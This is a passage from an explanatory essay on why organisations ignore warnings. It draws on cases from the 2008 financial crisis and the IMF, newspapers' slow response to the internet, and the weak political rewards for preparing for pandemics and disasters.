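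Depending on who pays them, experts may therefore have an incentive to hide their worries, as a bank economist might, or to exaggerate them, as an independent consultant might. This makes lone warnings less informative, and gives officials a fair reason to discount those from people who make a living from pessimistic forecasts.

### Smoke in the waiting room

People may also stay silent because the silence of others reassures them. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students in New York to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then pumped smoke in through a vent. Within six minutes, 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two strangers who had secretly agreed to ignore it.

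Latané and Darley also put three real participants in the room together. Somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups. If each participant had been as likely to report it as a person alone, somebody would have done so in 98% of the groups.

Students who had stayed put generally said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each person in a group tries to look calm while working out what is happening, and assumes the others really are calm. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people have private doubts and wrongly assume that the others don't. Unlike a cascade, it can happen without anyone having had evidence of safety.

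The smoke experiment was small, with only ten students in the condition with passive strangers. Colleagues can also ask one another what they think more easily than strangers can. But a professional who asks whether the banking system is about to fail may look foolish in a way that a student asking about smoke does not.

### What Born, Rajan and Roubini said

In the early 2000s American lenders gave more and more mortgages to people who might not be able to repay them. Banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them around the world, a process called securitisation. House prices peaked in 2006, defaults rose, and by the summer of 2007 banks were wary of lending to one another. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and the panic spread worldwide.

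One of the earliest warnings concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a paper in which she asked whether derivatives that banks traded privately needed more disclosure and oversight. The Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of the securities regulator responded the same day with a joint statement of "grave concerns". They feared that the paper itself would cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legal.

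That autumn the Federal Reserve had to arrange a rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivative positions. Congress nevertheless barred Born's agency from making new rules on such derivatives until the following spring. Born left in 1999, and in 2000 Congress removed most of these contracts from the agency's authority. In September 2008 the government lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, partly because AIG had sold derivatives that protected other firms against losses on mortgage securities.

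Raghuram Rajan was the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and is meant to alert them to risks. In August 2005 he told a meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that new financial products could make the world more dangerous. He argued that managers had growing incentives to take hidden risks and that a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to one another. He asked his audience to prepare for a "low probability but highly costly downturn". Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "slightly Luddite" and largely misguided.

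In September 2006 Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, predicted in a talk at the IMF that a housing bust would cause a deep recession and badly damage the institutions that held mortgage debt. According to a later profile in *The New York Times Magazine*, the moderator joked about needing a stiff drink, and the economist who replied objected that Roubini had not used a mathematical model.

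Roubini's record gave listeners some reason to doubt him. He and Brad Setser had warned in 2005 that foreigners might soon stop financing America's deficits, which would send the dollar down sharply. But the dollar rose during the crisis, as investors looked for safety.

These warnings were credible, but none was a complete forecast of 2008. Born didn't predict a housing crash, Rajan gave no date, and Roubini was clearest about housing and the recession. All three had excellent access to the people who could have acted, and those people heard them and disagreed.

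### Groupthink, silos and self-censorship at the IMF

The IMF is a useful case because it later let its Independent Evaluation Office examine its documents and interview its staff. The office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) covers 2004 to 2007 and judges the IMF by whether it noticed the growing risks, not by whether it predicted the date of the crisis.

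The IMF noticed some of the warning signs. Its report on financial stability mentioned risky mortgages, complicated securities and heavy borrowing, but its headline messages stayed optimistic. In April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, the IMF wrote that a slowing housing market would probably have little effect on the financial sector. It recommended the light regulation of the United States and Britain to other rich countries. In its 2007 review of Iceland, whose banks had grown to almost ten times the size of the national economy, it said the banks looked able to withstand large shocks.

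The Independent Evaluation Office blames this partly on groupthink, a term popularized by the psychologist Irving Janis. It uses the term to mean the tendency of close-knit, similar people to think within one set of assumptions and never challenge them. Most of the IMF's staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline banks and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. They were also somewhat in awe of the American and British central banks, which had more economists and better data.

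Another cause was that the IMF's departments worked in isolation from one another. In one survey, almost half of the respondents from the departments that advise individual countries said they seldom or never used the IMF's own financial stability report. Reviewers' comments on drafts often arrived too late to change them.

Fear also contributed. Several senior staff said that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Others thought there were limits to how far they could criticise the governments that own most of the IMF. In October 2009, a department responsible for some of the hardest-hit countries surveyed its staff.

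| View of the staff | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| Work on crisis risks should be a priority | 98% |
| Poor incentives are a hurdle to work comparing countries | About 85% |
| Managers had not given enough intellectual leadership | Well over half |
| "Your ideas and opinions are considered and listened to" | Just under half |
| Other departments hear our voice in reviews | Under a third |
| Country teams learn enough from one another | One fifth |

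The survey took place a year after Lehman failed, when staff had strong reasons to look for faults in the organisation and to say that crisis risks mattered. It also covered only one department and included no comparison with an institution that did better.

The IMF's staff replied that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had probably considered contrarian views and wrongly judged them weaker than the mainstream evidence. They also pointed out that the few people who had seen the crisis coming were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, so hiring a more varied staff might not have helped. Their reply is strong because anyone can find groupthink in a group that turned out to be wrong, and experiments have given only mixed support to Janis's claim that close-knit groups make worse decisions.

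The IMF's internal documents also show more disagreement than the word "herding" suggests. Most of the staff who reviewed the 2006 financial stability reports doubted the claim that financial innovation had made banks more resilient, as did the managers and many Executive Board members. One director had said in 2005 that the staff were describing "the calm before the storm". People put their doubts in writing, but nobody had the job of following them up. The IMF likewise put Rajan's speech on its website but left it out of its work programme. When the evaluators asked why, the most common answer was that his concerns had a low probability. Rajan had said so himself, but by the cost rule a low probability was no reason to ignore them.

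The best evidence of self-censorship, or at least of excessive deference, comes from comparing countries. The same IMF unit covered Britain and Ireland. It warned Ireland that an overheated property market could hurt its banks, but its discussions with Britain about falling house prices concentrated on consumer spending. The warning to Ireland shows that the unit's economists knew property could endanger banks. The IMF also left rich countries out of its regular exercise to find vulnerable economies. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments they were on the list.

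Biagio Bossone, who contributed to the evaluation, went further on VoxEU, arguing that American influence had shaped what the IMF's economists thought as well as what they dared to say. The United States had refused repeated requests for a full assessment of its financial sector. The Independent Evaluation Office found no open American pressure to change the IMF's messages. It also doubted that an assessment would have helped much, because Britain's assessment in 2006 had been reassuring.

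Staff also said that they couldn't see where the risks lay because banks and supervisors hadn't shared the data. The evaluators answered that the IMF had ignored much of the data it did have, such as figures on credit growth and household debt. In April 2008 the IMF estimated, without new access to data, that losses might reach $1 trillion. The evaluators' argument is stronger, though the estimate came after the trouble had started, when economists knew what to look for.

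### The record of recession forecasts

The IMF was not unusual. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) collected forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, and found 153. They checked how many of these the average private forecaster and the IMF had predicted at various dates.

| Date of forecast | Private forecasters | IMF |
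|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 of 153 | 6 of 153 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 81 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 113 |

Private growth forecasts for these recession years, made in April of the year before, were on average almost 6 percentage points too high. In October of the recession year itself, private forecasters still expected growth in 35 cases. Loungani and Trehan cite an earlier study in which consensus forecasts made in April of the year before missed 70 of 72 recessions. According to Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019), Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting found that the IMF had predicted only 4 of 469 downturns since 1988 by the spring of the year before.

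False alarms were rare. Out of 1,153 years without a recession, private forecasters had wrongly predicted one by the previous April in only eight.

These counts make forecasters look worse than they were. A growth forecast is a single number, which can be positive even when there is a serious chance of recession. Suppose an economist sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 3% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. An honest forecast would be the average, which is growth of 1.2%. A government that saw only that number would not learn about the 30% chance of a fall, which it needs to know to decide whether to prepare.

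The errors of the private and official forecasts were almost the same, with a correlation above 0.9. Forecasters who use the same statistics and similar models will make the same mistakes without copying anyone, so this similarity isn't proof of herding. It is evidence against the popular explanation that private economists are optimistic because their clients dislike bad news, since the IMF has different clients and did no better.

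An and colleagues also found that forecasters underestimated strong booms. They take this as a sign that forecasters lack information or revise their views too slowly, as people tend to when evidence is strong. An incentive to be optimistic would not explain the missed booms, but a fear of standing out would explain why forecasters missed both booms and recessions, so the finding doesn't rule out herding to protect reputations.

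### Did the experts believe that housing was safe?

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked at what bankers who sold mortgage securities did with their own money, to test whether they knew that a crash was coming. If they knew and kept selling anyway, the main problem was greed or fear, but better incentives would not have stopped bankers who sincerely thought that housing was safe.

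"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" (2014) studied 400 people who worked in securitisation, mostly middle managers, chosen from the guest list of a 2006 industry conference. It used public records to trace every home they bought or sold, and compared them with 400 lawyers outside property law and 400 financial analysts who didn't cover housebuilders. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, so the comparison with them helps to separate the effect of beliefs about housing from that of large bonuses.

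Managers who expected a crash would have sold homes, or at least not bought more, between 2004 and 2006. In 2005, for every 100 homeowners in each group, the securitisation managers made 12 purchases of a second home or a more expensive replacement, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The managers were also less likely than either group to sell that year. After adjustments for age and for owning several homes, the managers' purchase rate differed significantly from the analysts' but not from the lawyers'. Over the decade, the managers did worse financially from housing than both other groups.

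Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of the study "somewhat flimsy". People buy houses to live in, and some investors who were betting against the housing market bought mansions. This is a fair objection to reading much into any one purchase, but a weaker one to comparing groups, since lawyers and analysts want nice houses too. The buyer's wealth also matters, because a hedge fund founder can easily absorb a loss on a mansion. Cheng and colleagues admit that they could not see whether the managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as betting against housebuilders' shares. Middle managers with good mortgages may have known little about how poorer borrowers were doing.

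Records from inside the industry suggest that some analysts had considered a crash and thought it very unlikely. Kristopher Gerardi and colleagues (2008) found a 2005 report in which analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated losses on risky mortgages under several scenarios. In the worst one, which they labelled "meltdown", house prices fell by 5% a year for three years and losses reached about 17%. Their estimate of the damage was reasonable, but they gave the scenario a probability of only 5%.

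Even a 5% chance of a crisis would have justified some precautions, such as borrowing less, so underestimating the risk can explain only part of what the banks did. Profit probably explains some of the rest. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, said that while the music was playing "you've got to get up and dance". Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010) calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out about $2.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and kept it when their firms collapsed.

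Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found that bank chief executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis and lost heavily on them. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did no better than others. These findings fit sincere overconfidence better than a deliberate plan to sell before the crash, though executives who earned fortunes from their beliefs also had little reason to question them.

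Sincere belief is evidence against the idea that people in the industry mostly saw the danger and kept quiet, but it is consistent with an information cascade, in which people really do believe the wrong answer. A manager in 2005 could see that large banks, rating agencies and regulators all treated mortgage securities as safe, and may have reasonably concluded that these institutions had checked the risks. Nobody has shown that the belief spread this way. Thousands of analysts could instead have independently drawn the same wrong conclusion because house prices across the United States had not fallen sharply since the 1930s.

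Shared false belief therefore seems the best single explanation for the failure to foresee the crisis, though self-censorship made the failure worse at the IMF and the pursuit of profit made it worse at the banks. Born's case fits none of these explanations perfectly, because her opponents believed that sophisticated traders could look after themselves but were also defending their own agencies' jurisdiction.

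### Timing a crisis and preparing for one

Many experts who suspected trouble had a better excuse for inaction, because nobody could say when it would come. In December 1996 the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan, publicly asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices, but American shares roughly doubled before they crashed in 2000. Michael Burry, a fund manager who began betting against mortgage bonds in 2005, was right, but he had to stop his investors from withdrawing their money before the bets paid off.

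Loungani and Trehan note that recessions often follow unpredictable shocks, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Forecasters found recoveries much easier to predict. Most recessions in rich countries had lasted less than a year, so it was safe to assume that the next one would too.

An investor who bets on a crash needs to know roughly when it will happen, but a regulator who wants banks to hold more capital (money that can absorb losses) doesn't. Rajan was asking for closer supervision, which would have been useful whether the crisis came in 2006 or 2010. Economists who failed to forecast a recession in 2008 can reasonably cite the difficulty of timing, but that difficulty does little to excuse the officials who let banks become so fragile.

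Later research suggests that crises are more predictable than many economists believed at the time. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor (2012) studied 14 countries from 1870 to 2008 and found that rapid growth in lending was a useful warning sign. Robin Greenwood and colleagues (2022) studied crises around the world since the Second World War. They found that when lending and asset prices had both risen quickly for three years, the chance of a financial crisis in the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times.

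A regulator who acted on every such signal would still face a false alarm more often than not. But suppose a crisis costs 10% of a year's national income and tighter rules would prevent a fifth of the loss. By the cost rule, the rules are worth up to 0.14% of national income in normal times and up to 0.8% when the signal appears. A measure that cost 0.5% would be a waste in an ordinary year and a bargain during a boom. (The figures for the loss and the effect of the rules are invented.)

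Researchers who look back can choose the indicators that worked, so a regulator in 2005 would probably have done worse than these figures suggest. The same problem affects an IMF exercise from 2009, which found that data from 2006 would have marked the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks. But Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had already published the basic idea in 2002, in a paper on using rapid growth in credit and asset prices to spot an approaching crisis.

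## Why established organisations keep their routines: newspapers and the internet

Unlike most bankers and economists before 2008, who did not believe that a crisis was coming, many newspaper executives in the 1990s believed that computer networks threatened their business. Some of them spent a lot of money preparing, but it did them little good. Robert Kaiser's *The Bad News About the News*, published by Brookings, puts the advertising revenue of all American newspapers at $63.5 billion in 2000 and about $23 billion in 2013.

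An organisation can believe a warning, find the money to respond, and still respond badly because its staff keep working as they always have.

### Two early warnings

Robert Ingle was executive editor of the San Jose *Mercury News*, the main paper in Silicon Valley. In January 1990, before the web existed, he wrote a report for Tony Ridder, who ran the newspaper division of the paper's owner, Knight Ridder. According to CJR's *The Newspaper That Almost Seized the Future* (2011), Ingle foresaw homes full of computers with modems, portable devices with flat screens, and "communities of interest" whose members would meet electronically. He expected newspapers to matter for years, but warned that competitors would arrive. At the time, papers like his dominated local news and classified advertising, small notices for jobs, homes and cars.

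Ingle asked for an experiment called Mercury Center, which would offer readers a range of electronic services and let them decide which ones survived. It had to be cheap, because Knight Ridder had lost $50 million on Viewtron, a premature attempt to deliver news and shopping through television sets. He also wanted it inside the newsroom, and wrote that making it a separate enterprise would be "crippling if not fatal".

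Kaiser, then the *Post*'s managing editor, gave his own warning in a memo on 6 August 1992, just after attending a conference that Apple organised in Japan. Ihle (2025) reprints most of the memo. Kaiser passed on a prediction that by 2000 cheap personal computers would process a billion instructions a second, 20 times as many as in 1992. He saw that computers could sort advertisements much better than a printed page could. For example, a parent looking for a car for a student could get a list of every small car priced at $5,000 to $7,000 with under 60,000 miles on it.

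Kaiser wanted two research projects to start immediately. One would design electronic classifieds, though the *Post* would "reserve the right to postpone implementation" until it was confident of making more money or deterring a competitor. The other would design an electronic newspaper, which he thought should be more like a computer game with a serious purpose than a newspaper on a screen. He added that nobody at the conference would predict the end of newspapers. He and Ingle were largely right about the technology but underestimated the damage to newspapers.

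### What the two companies did

Knight Ridder launched Mercury Center on America Online (AOL) in 1993 and moved it to the web in January 1995, before almost any other newspaper. The company then promoted Ingle, who got all 28 of its daily papers online within a year.

At Knight Ridder, the printed newspaper continued to take priority over online work. When Mercury Center asked journalists for something to post online, they replied that they had a newspaper to put out. The sales staff saw the project as an intrusion on their time. Charlene Li, who developed new products there, found that every idea had to go through an innovation committee and bring in revenue within six months. Early reports showed that users cared less about the day's articles than about searchable archives and a service that found stories on subjects they chose. Users were willing to pay extra for both services, but Knight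 Ridder never built its online business around them.

Ingle also wanted the papers to share technology and sell online advertising together. Each paper's publisher, the executive who ran it, could do much as he or she liked as long as the paper delivered its profits. *A Cautionary Tale for Old Media* (2007) describes a meeting in late 1998 at which Ingle accused the publishers of moving too slowly and they attacked him in return. Within weeks Ridder, by then the chief executive, moved Ingle to a different job.

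When editors asked Ridder in the mid-1990s what kept him up at night, he answered "electronic classified". He was right to worry, since job advertising at the *Mercury News* fell from $121.5 million in 2000 to $17.9 million in 2003.

The *Post*'s leaders took their warning seriously too. In *A vision into the future of newspapers*, Potts (2014) recalls building a prototype electronic newspaper within days of reading Kaiser's memo. The company then created a digital division and eventually spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet in Riptide's *Donald Graham*, a 2013 interview, the company's chairman estimated that 99% of the *Post*'s site in 1995 was newspaper articles, which Kaiser had warned against.

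Graham thought one of the company's central failures was not hiring first-rate engineers. Dan Froomkin, a former editor of the website, wrote in CJR in 2013 that it had too few journalists and too little technical support, while the big news at headquarters in the late 1990s was the purchase of new printing presses. Both were looking back on a decline, and few editors think they have enough staff. But the presses and the contents of the site suggest that the *Post* still thought of itself as a printed newspaper. It made a profit of $143 million in 2004 and lost $164 million in 2009, a fall that RealClearBooks' *Bad News* (2019) attributes to the financial crisis as well as the internet.

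### Resource rigidity and routine rigidity

Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard Business School, argued in 2005 that organisations fail to adapt in two different ways. Resource rigidity is a failure to shift money and people to respond to a new threat, as when a newspaper refuses to pay for a website. Routine rigidity is a failure to change the working methods for using those resources, as when a newspaper pays for a large website but fills it with articles from the printed paper.

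The distinction helps settle an old disagreement about how organisations respond to threats. Experiments on choice suggest that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so a threat should make managers bolder. But in 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that threats make organisations more rigid, because leaders tighten control, consider less information and fall back on what they already do well. This is called threat rigidity. Gilbert concluded that a strong sense of threat has both effects, since it frees money but makes routines harder to change.

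He based this on a study of newspapers, which he described in Nieman Reports. Over two and a half years, he worked with Clayton Christensen, a Harvard colleague known for his theory of why successful companies fail. They did field research on 18 leading newspaper companies and surveyed the online managers of the 100 largest metropolitan papers in the United States. They also carried out 71 interviews with people from chief executives to sales staff.

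At first, newspaper managers rejected the internet because it made no sense by their usual measures. Once they saw it as a threat, they invested aggressively. But the fear also shaped how they ran the new business, and they spent the money narrowly, on products and sales methods they already had.

In the autumn 2000 survey, 54% of the online managers called the internet a powerful or extremely powerful threat. About half the newspapers took more than 75% of their site's content straight from print. Gilbert and Christensen then compared the sites, allowing for market size, number of online staff, local internet use and launch date. Sites separate from the print organisation scored more than twice as high on a measure of innovation and had nearly 4 million more page views a month. Among the separate sites, those whose managers still worried about the effect on print were less innovative and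 reached less of their market.

Gilbert advised companies to use the threat to secure funding, then give the money to a separate unit that treats the new technology as an opportunity. The survey supports separation better than it supports the claim that fear led companies to commit money. That claim rests mainly on the fieldwork. Separation may not have caused the greater innovation and page views, because bolder companies may have been more willing to set up separate units. Those measures also don't show whether the companies made more profit.

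The two memo cases only partly support Gilbert's advice. Mercury Center fits it, since the project began in a corner of the newsroom, as Ingle had insisted, and journalists there called it "Bob Ingle's new train set". But Graham did much of what Gilbert would later recommend, and the *Post*'s site still consisted almost entirely of articles. He had moved the digital work outside the newspaper, so that its head wouldn't be just another executive at the paper's weekly meeting, and had told colleagues to see it as an opportunity.

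*Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change* (König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl, 2021) repeated Gilbert's study with records from book retailers and telecommunications companies. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" (*Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*). A single scale from threat to opportunity could not explain what these companies did. How much control managers felt they had also mattered, according to ESCP's summary of the research, *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*.

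The prospect of a loss led managers to commit money only when they felt moderately in control. Presumably those who felt helpless saw no point in spending, and those who felt fully in control saw no need. The prospect of a gain could also lead managers to commit money if they felt in control, so fear isn't necessary, contrary to what Gilbert had thought. Separate units did encourage experiments, as he had found. These are case studies from two industries, so they can show that Gilbert's rule has exceptions but not how common the exceptions are. If they are right, someone who warns an organisation should give its managers something they can do about the threat, since alarm alone may lead them to spend money badly or not at all.

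### Cannibalisation

Sometimes an established company keeps its routines because changing them would lower its profit. Its new product may take sales from its old one, which is called cannibalisation. Suppose an online service would earn 10 a year but reduce a newspaper's existing profit by 8. The service is worth 10 a year to a new company but only 2 to the newspaper. If building it costs the equivalent of 5 a year, the new company will build it and the newspaper won't. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the basic point in 1962.

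The answer changes if someone else is going to build the service anyway. The newspaper will then lose the 8 whatever it does, so getting there first is worth the full 10. If q is the probability that a rival would otherwise launch the service, its value to the newspaper is

10 − 8 × (1 − q) = 2 + 8q

At a cost of 5, the newspaper should build it if q is above 37.5%. This assumes that launching first keeps the rival out.

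Dan Finnigan, who later ran Knight Ridder's digital business, used this argument on publishers who feared that a national jobs website would take their local advertisements. They were not pleased when he told them that if they didn't cannibalise their own business, someone else would. Knight Ridder judged publishers on their own papers' profits, so the 8 came out of the publisher's results while the 10 went to another part of the company. Hilary Schneider, who took over the digital business later, began crediting papers with the online sales their staff made. Online revenue tripled to $200 million in three years, though online advertising was growing quickly everywhere.

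Kaiser's plan to design electronic classifieds and hold them back makes sense if a company can identify its rivals in advance. In 1997 Ingle thought the main danger was Sidewalk, Microsoft's network of city guides. Meanwhile Craig Newmark was running Craigslist, a free listings site, part time from a flat in San Francisco, and it later took much of the classified business.

Some of the fear of cannibalisation was misplaced. Gilbert asked papers in his field study for their 25 biggest print advertisers and their 25 biggest online advertisers. Across all the papers, only seven advertisers appeared on both lists, out of a possible 200. But this is weak evidence about the customers Craigslist took, who were the thousands of people placing a single small advertisement.

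A worse problem for newspapers was that an online product could earn much less than it took from the print business. Newmark did not face this problem because he had no existing profits to lose. Online advertisements brought in about a seventh as much as printed ones, and leaders at the *Mercury News* feared that a free website would turn a $250 million business into a $25 million one. Suppose a new service would earn $1 million and take $8 million from print. If a rival is certain to launch it, the newspaper loses the $8 million either way, and launching first gains it only $1 million.

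### Companies that adapted

Microsoft was also slow to see the internet's importance, but then changed course quickly. In January 1994 a young employee, James Allard, wrote a memo urging the company to take the internet seriously. In May 1995 Bill Gates, the chief executive, sent senior staff a memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave", in which he gave the internet "the highest level of importance". Microsoft released its own web browser that August, based on software licensed from another company, and soon gave it away free. By the end of the decade Microsoft's browser had overtaken that of Netscape, the early leader.

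Gates could give orders to his whole company, while Ingle had to persuade 28 publishers. The browser also suited Microsoft's existing routines. The company's engineers already wrote software, it could include the browser with Windows, and the browser protected the profits from Windows instead of reducing them. American courts later found that some of Microsoft's tactics against Netscape were illegal. Microsoft did no better than the newspapers with Sidewalk, which was further from its usual work, and sold it in 1999.

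The Norwegian newspaper group Schibsted is a closer comparison. In 2000 its paper *Aftenposten* and four regional papers launched Finn.no, a classified advertising website. Finn.no was a separate company, free to take business from the papers that owned it. Schibsted bought a similar Swedish site, Blocket, in 2003 and helped launch Leboncoin in France in 2006. Online classifieds became Schibsted's main source of profit.

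Nine American newspaper companies also tried working together, forming New Century Network in 1995 to share news and sell national advertising. In 1998 they voted 5–4 to close it. Graham blamed "stupidity" and hiring the wrong person to run it. Finn had several owners too, so shared ownership doesn't explain the network's failure by itself. But Finn had a simpler task, because it sold a service its owners already knew people would pay for. Craigslist also never became a serious rival in Norway, so it is hard to say how much credit Schibsted's managers deserve. The group adapted without making newspapers a good business again, and in 2024 it sold them to a foundation that was its largest shareholder and kept the classified sites.

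*Unpacking the Disruption Process* (Cozzolino, Verona and Rothaermel, 2018) studied GEDI, an Italian group that owned the newspaper *La Repubblica*. Its managers experimented early, when the internet looked like an opportunity, and turned to alliances and acquisitions once new competitors became a threat. In 2016 GEDI made a profit of €11.9 million on revenue of €705 million, while its rival Gruppo 24 Ore lost €92.6 million. But GEDI's profit was still less than 2% of revenue, whereas the *Mercury News* in the 1990s had profit margins of 23% in bad years and more than 30% in good ones.

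### Were newspapers right to take the profits?

Such small rewards support a defence of the newspapers. If a product will decline whatever its owner does, it may be best to collect the profits while they last, a strategy called harvesting. The *Post* made more than $120 million a year in the late 1990s, while Knight Ridder's digital business lost $46 million in 2000. Bankers had valued that business at $547 million early that year, but technology shares crashed in April and the company never managed to float it on the stock market. Bob Ryan, who helped to run Mercury Center, told Poynter (2025) that he didn't think the question of what would have worked better had an answer.

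A simple calculation shows when harvesting is right. Suppose a newspaper can give up 20 a year for ten years for a chance at a business that will then earn 100 a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the sacrifice is worth about 123 today, and the new business, if it succeeds, about 386. The investment is worth making only if the chance of success is above 32%. Few people in 1995 could have justified that much confidence in any one online venture.

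But newspaper companies didn't harvest consistently. A company that expects a product to decline should put as little new money into it as possible. Knight Ridder bought more newspapers in 1997, including *The Kansas City Star*, soon after selling its cable television systems. It also sold its stake in Netscape. The *Post* bought presses. These are the decisions of companies that expected print to last. The defence fits the Washington Post Company as a whole better, because the company invested in cable television and education and mostly avoided buying other papers.

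The crash of 2000 was a good reason to avoid large investments in the internet, but not small ones. Graham recalled that the Tribune Company, another newspaper group, bought about 5% of AOL when it was small and invested in many other start-ups. Nearly all the others disappeared, but Tribune lost little on them compared with what it made on AOL. Knight Ridder turned down a stake in eBay in 1996, and the *Post* considered Google in 1998 but did nothing.

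Those refusals look worse in hindsight. Mary Jean Connors, a Knight Ridder executive, said that the company "looked at a million things" and nobody could tell which one would succeed. That fairly answers the criticism that Knight Ridder should have picked eBay, but the same uncertainty was a reason to buy several small stakes. Li thought Viewtron had helped make the company too afraid of failure to do so.

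These companies had good reasons, under the cost rule, not to stake everything on the internet. They underreacted most clearly by not taking cheaper steps, such as acting on what Mercury Center's users were willing to pay for, sharing technology between papers, and hiring engineers. None of these steps required a confident forecast of when print would collapse.

Ingle blamed the stock market for Knight Ridder's failure. He thought the internet had developed too slowly for a company whose shareholders wanted growth every quarter and could force a sale, as they did in 2006. The *Post* had more time, because the Graham family controlled the company. Graham said he would have accepted losses of $100 million a year for four or five years if someone had shown him a way out for newspapers. The *Post* also moved early on job advertisements. With software from a start-up called Junglee, it entered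 the online market three years before other papers. It still led that market in Washington in 2013, but Graham said there wasn't much of the business left.

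## Who pays for preparation and who gets the credit: pandemics

The Graham family could at least hope to profit from the money it spent on the internet. A government that prepares for a pandemic spends money every year and, if all goes well, has no visible result to point to. A different government may be in office when the disease arrives, and much of the benefit may go to people in other countries.

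Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 has about a 2% chance of starting in any given year. Suppose a programme of laboratories and stockpiles costs a country $200 million a year and would save it $20 billion in a pandemic that bad. By the cost rule, the programme is worth $400 million a year, twice its cost. But there is a 92% chance that no such pandemic will start during a four-year term, so the minister who pays for the programme will probably leave office before it has saved anything. If the pandemic does come, voters will see the losses that the programme failed to prevent but not the $20 billion it saved.

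Now suppose that three quarters of the saving goes to other countries, as it might with a laboratory that spots outbreaks early. The programme is then worth only $100 million a year to the country that pays for it. A far-sighted government that cares only about its own citizens will refuse to fund it, although the benefit to the world would be twice the cost.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward preparation for natural disasters. They matched presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties with federal spending in each county on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood barriers. They looked at whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, after allowing for the national swing.

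When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party won about 0.8 percentage points more of the vote there. At that rate, an extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Presidents seem to have responded to these incentives, since between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

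Yet preparedness appeared to work very well. When preparedness spending was 1% higher over two election cycles, damage in the next cycle was about 0.1% lower. One percent of the spending was $6.7 million, and 0.1% of the damage was about $49 million, so each dollar saved about $7 in one cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimated a total saving of about $15 per dollar, assuming that the benefit would continue but be worth about a third less in each later cycle because of interest and wear.

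The $15 figure is now standard in writing on disasters, but it is imprecise. The study's margin of error runs from about $3 to $28, though even $3 would be a good return. The figure is also an average for past projects, and the next project may be worth less if officials have already built the most urgent ones. Preparing for a pandemic could have a quite different return, since masks expire while a levee lasts for decades.

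Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, though voters didn't favour money spent just before an election over money spent a year or two earlier. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief for a whole community, such as clearing debris. This suggests that people may respond more to receiving a payment than to whether money is spent before or after a disaster. The data are insufficient to confirm this, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

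### Do voters oppose prevention or fail to notice it?

*Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) found a similar voting pattern among French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Disasters hurt the mayors' chances. Prevention plans reduced the damage to town budgets, but voters did not reward the mayors for the plans.

Mexico City, where the government helped households withstand water shortages, is an exception. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, found that neighbourhoods in the programme supported the party that ran it more than similar neighbourhoods outside it did. The benefit went to particular households, who could notice it without waiting for a rare catastrophe.

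Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in southern Malawi, where it floods almost every year, to choose between hypothetical candidates. Hartmann randomly varied what each candidate had done about flooding and whether it had worked. People preferred candidates who had worked on relief to those who had worked on preparedness. But when they learned that the preparedness had succeeded, they valued it about as much as successful relief. They seem to have doubted that preparations would work, and the same doubt deters cautious governments.

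*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) is the main challenge to the idea that voters are myopic. In its surveys, a large majority of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, including for public health disasters, even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. In real referendums, measures to prevent disasters passed as often as others. The paper also cites Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

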